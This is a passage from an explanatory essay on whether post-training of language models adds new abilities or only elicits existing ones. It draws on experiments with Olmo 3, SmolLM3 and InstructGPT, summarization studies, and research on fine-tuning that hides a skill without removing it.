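For English to French translation, the base model Olmo 3 7B scored 22.6 BLEU by itself and 34.4 with a program of 3,992 bits. That is about 500 bytes, or a short paragraph of plain text. The program can hold somewhat more text than that because the model is used to decompress it, but still far too little to teach French. Almost everything the model needed for the better translations must already have been in its weights. This agrees with the prompt experiments by Reynolds and McDonell.

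A program of 4,358 bits was enough for Olmo 3 32B to solve 72% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But getting the best possible score from a model often took a much larger program. The 7B model's scores on GSM8K kept improving until programs reached about 5 million bits, and those of SmolLM3, a smaller model, until about 50 billion bits, or 6 gigabytes.

This helps to explain why earlier researchers disagreed. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that some critics of the hypothesis showed that performance keeps rising with more fine-tuning, and concluded that later training teaches new abilities. Both findings can be true of the same model, since it may need very little information to get most of the way to its best score and much more to get the rest of the way. Whether later training "only brings out" a skill then depends on how well a model must perform to count as having it.

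After the developers' later training, the same models performed close to their best with programs of only about 10,000 bits, and their best scores were higher. SmolLM3 rose from 58% to 83% on GSM8K. Later training therefore made existing abilities easier to reach and also improved them. However, the developers of both model families had included GSM8K training data in that stage, so some of the gain may come from practice on nearly identical problems.

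### What people think of the summaries

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, compared an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 with two systems that had trained on standard collections of news summaries. BRIO, a specialised summariser, had the best published scores at the time. T0 had learned many tasks from written instructions, summarising among them. To keep memorised articles out of the test, the researchers used 100 recent articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC. Three people read each set of summaries and chose the best and worst, with ties allowed. This is how often a majority chose each system's summary as the best:

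| System | CNN | BBC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, instruction-tuned | 58% | 57% |
| BRIO | 36% | 20% |
| T0 | 8% | 30% |

ROUGE gave the opposite ranking. On older BBC articles from XSum, BRIO scored 41.0 ROUGE-L and GPT-3 only 20.6. BRIO had learned to imitate XSum's reference summaries, whereas GPT-3, as far as the researchers knew, had not trained on them. A low ROUGE score can therefore reflect a difference in style from the reference rather than a bad summary. Small changes in ROUGE are thus a poor guide to how later training affected summarising.

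The study did not include the base model, so it can't show whether instruction tuning was responsible for GPT-3's success. T0 was also instruction-tuned, and people liked its summaries of CNN articles least, so instruction tuning is evidently not enough on its own.

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), people rated summaries by ten language models. The models ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, according to *Zero-shot Conversational Summarization Evaluations with small Large Language Models* (2023). The best model did as well as freelance writers hired for the study, which concluded that instruction tuning was the key factor, more important than model size.

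The base models may have been unable to write a good summary, or they may not have treated the prompt as a request for one. The InstructGPT results suggest that the second problem explains part of the gap. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen few-shot prompt. GPT-3 therefore won about twice as often with that prompt, though it still lost most comparisons.

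InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, such as summarising, it did so in 21% of its outputs, compared with 41% for GPT-3. That looks like a better skill rather than better recognition of the task, though the two are hard to separate. A model that continues a news story instead of summarising it will invent what happens next, and a reader checking for invented facts would count that as an error.

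Most plausibly, base models of this size could already write summaries, and later training made them do so reliably and in a form people like. This training may also have taught them to stay closer to the source. A study could test this by rating summaries from a base model and its tuned version, leaving out base model outputs that weren't clear attempts at a summary.

### Old abilities under a thin layer

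Fine-tuning can also seem to remove a skill, as it did with translation in InstructGPT. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) investigated whether fine-tuning really removes skills. They used small transformers and simple tasks so that they would know exactly what each model had learned.

In the main experiment, a model first learned to count how often a given letter, such as "a", appeared in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count "b" instead. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more "b" than it had "a", which allowed a shortcut:

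number of b's = number of a's + 1

A model that had rarely seen questions about "b" in pretraining tended to use the shortcut. It answered correctly when the pattern held and badly when it didn't. It also stopped counting "a" correctly, so its answers made it look as if it had exchanged one skill for another.

The old skill was still present inside the network. A probe that Jain and colleagues trained on the model's activations could still read off the number of a's. They then searched for the neurons whose removal would most improve counting of "a". Deleting 5 to 15 of them largely restored the old ability and made the new one worse. The researchers call this kind of thin, localised change a wrapper, meaning that the model still counted the a's but a few neurons altered the result.

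Brief retraining supported the same conclusion. The model relearned to count "a" within 100 to 1,000 steps if it had seen "b" fairly often in pretraining, but took about 3,000 steps if it had rarely seen "b". A comparison model that had not previously learned to count "a" needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate, which means larger changes to the weights at each step.

The researchers repeated the retraining test with models that write short children's stories. Pretraining had taught the models to include a plot twist on request, and fine-tuning then discouraged twists. After the most effective kind of fine-tuning, a classifier found twists in only 12% of stories, the same as for a model that had never trained on stories with twists. The researchers then trained both models on stories with twists. After 30 steps, the model that had learned twists in pretraining included one 56%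 of the time, compared with 31% for the other model. The samples seem to have been small, since nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, but the losses during retraining showed the same difference.

These experiments are convincing evidence that a model can stop showing an ability without losing it. They are less informative about how often this happens in large language models. The counting data contained a shortcut that let a model do well by slightly adjusting an existing skill, and the effect depended on gentle fine-tuning. With a higher learning rate and no shortcut, the attention patterns in one of the small models did change. Jain and colleagues also call their definition of a capability idealised, and a skill like translation has no single correct output for a probe to detect.

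A similar test on InstructGPT would show whether reinforcement learning had destroyed some of its ability to translate or only suppressed it. Researchers could briefly train it on ordinary web text with the translations removed. If its BLEU score quickly returned to GPT-3's level, its knowledge of French must have survived. A slow recovery that needed parallel text would suggest that the model was relearning to translate.

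Later training can also add knowledge, depending on the data. Fine-tuning on Xhosa text did this for Llama, but a model can learn little about French from a thousand conversations in English.

### When base models have already seen instructions

It is no longer safe to assume, as the discussion above does, that a base model has learned only from ordinary text. In 2024, Hewitt and colleagues wrote that including instruction data in pretraining was becoming common. They recognised that this would make their results less surprising, since the models would have learned to follow instructions before the experiment began. They therefore tested OLMo 7B as well as Llama 2. OLMo's developers had not intentionally put instruction data in its pretraining corpus, whereas Llama 2's corpus is not public. The two models gave similar results, which makes the main finding more credible.

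The word "pretraining" now also covers several stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a later generation of these models, divides the training of the base model into pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer texts. Midtraining generally uses a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset than the first stage, and developers can add question-answer pairs, worked solutions or text rewritten by another model. After midtraining, the model is still called a base model, because instruction tuning comes later.

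Even a small proportion of instructions and responses in the pretraining data can matter. If they had made up only one token in a thousand of PaLM's pretraining corpus, PaLM would have been trained on 780 million tokens of them, about a thousand times as much as the whole LIMA dataset. If such a model followed instructions after fine-tuning on 1,000 more examples, that would show very little about what it had learned from ordinary web pages.

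Some additions to a pretraining corpus would directly affect translating and summarising. Wang, Vawda and colleagues added translated summaries that other models had produced for the purpose, and these counted as pretraining text. Web pages can have the same effect by accident, because those collected since late 2022 include conversations with chat assistants that people have posted, including requests for summaries and translations.

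A fair test of what prediction teaches therefore requires a model whose training data is public at every stage, and a copy saved before any midtraining. Vergara-Browne and colleagues sensibly used copies from the end of the first stage for most of their experiments, but the first stage can contain instructions too. Researchers would also have to search the first-stage text for requests paired with responses, and ideally train a second model with those pairs removed, as Shao and colleagues did with bilingual documents.

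To test what later training adds, researchers would need to give the pretrained model several prompts, using articles and sentences newer than its training data. They would need to record how often it attempts the task and score the quality of those attempts separately. People should judge the summaries, because ROUGE can give higher scores to the ones people like less. Running the same tests on the tuned version of the model would show whether later training had made it attempt the task more often or do it better.
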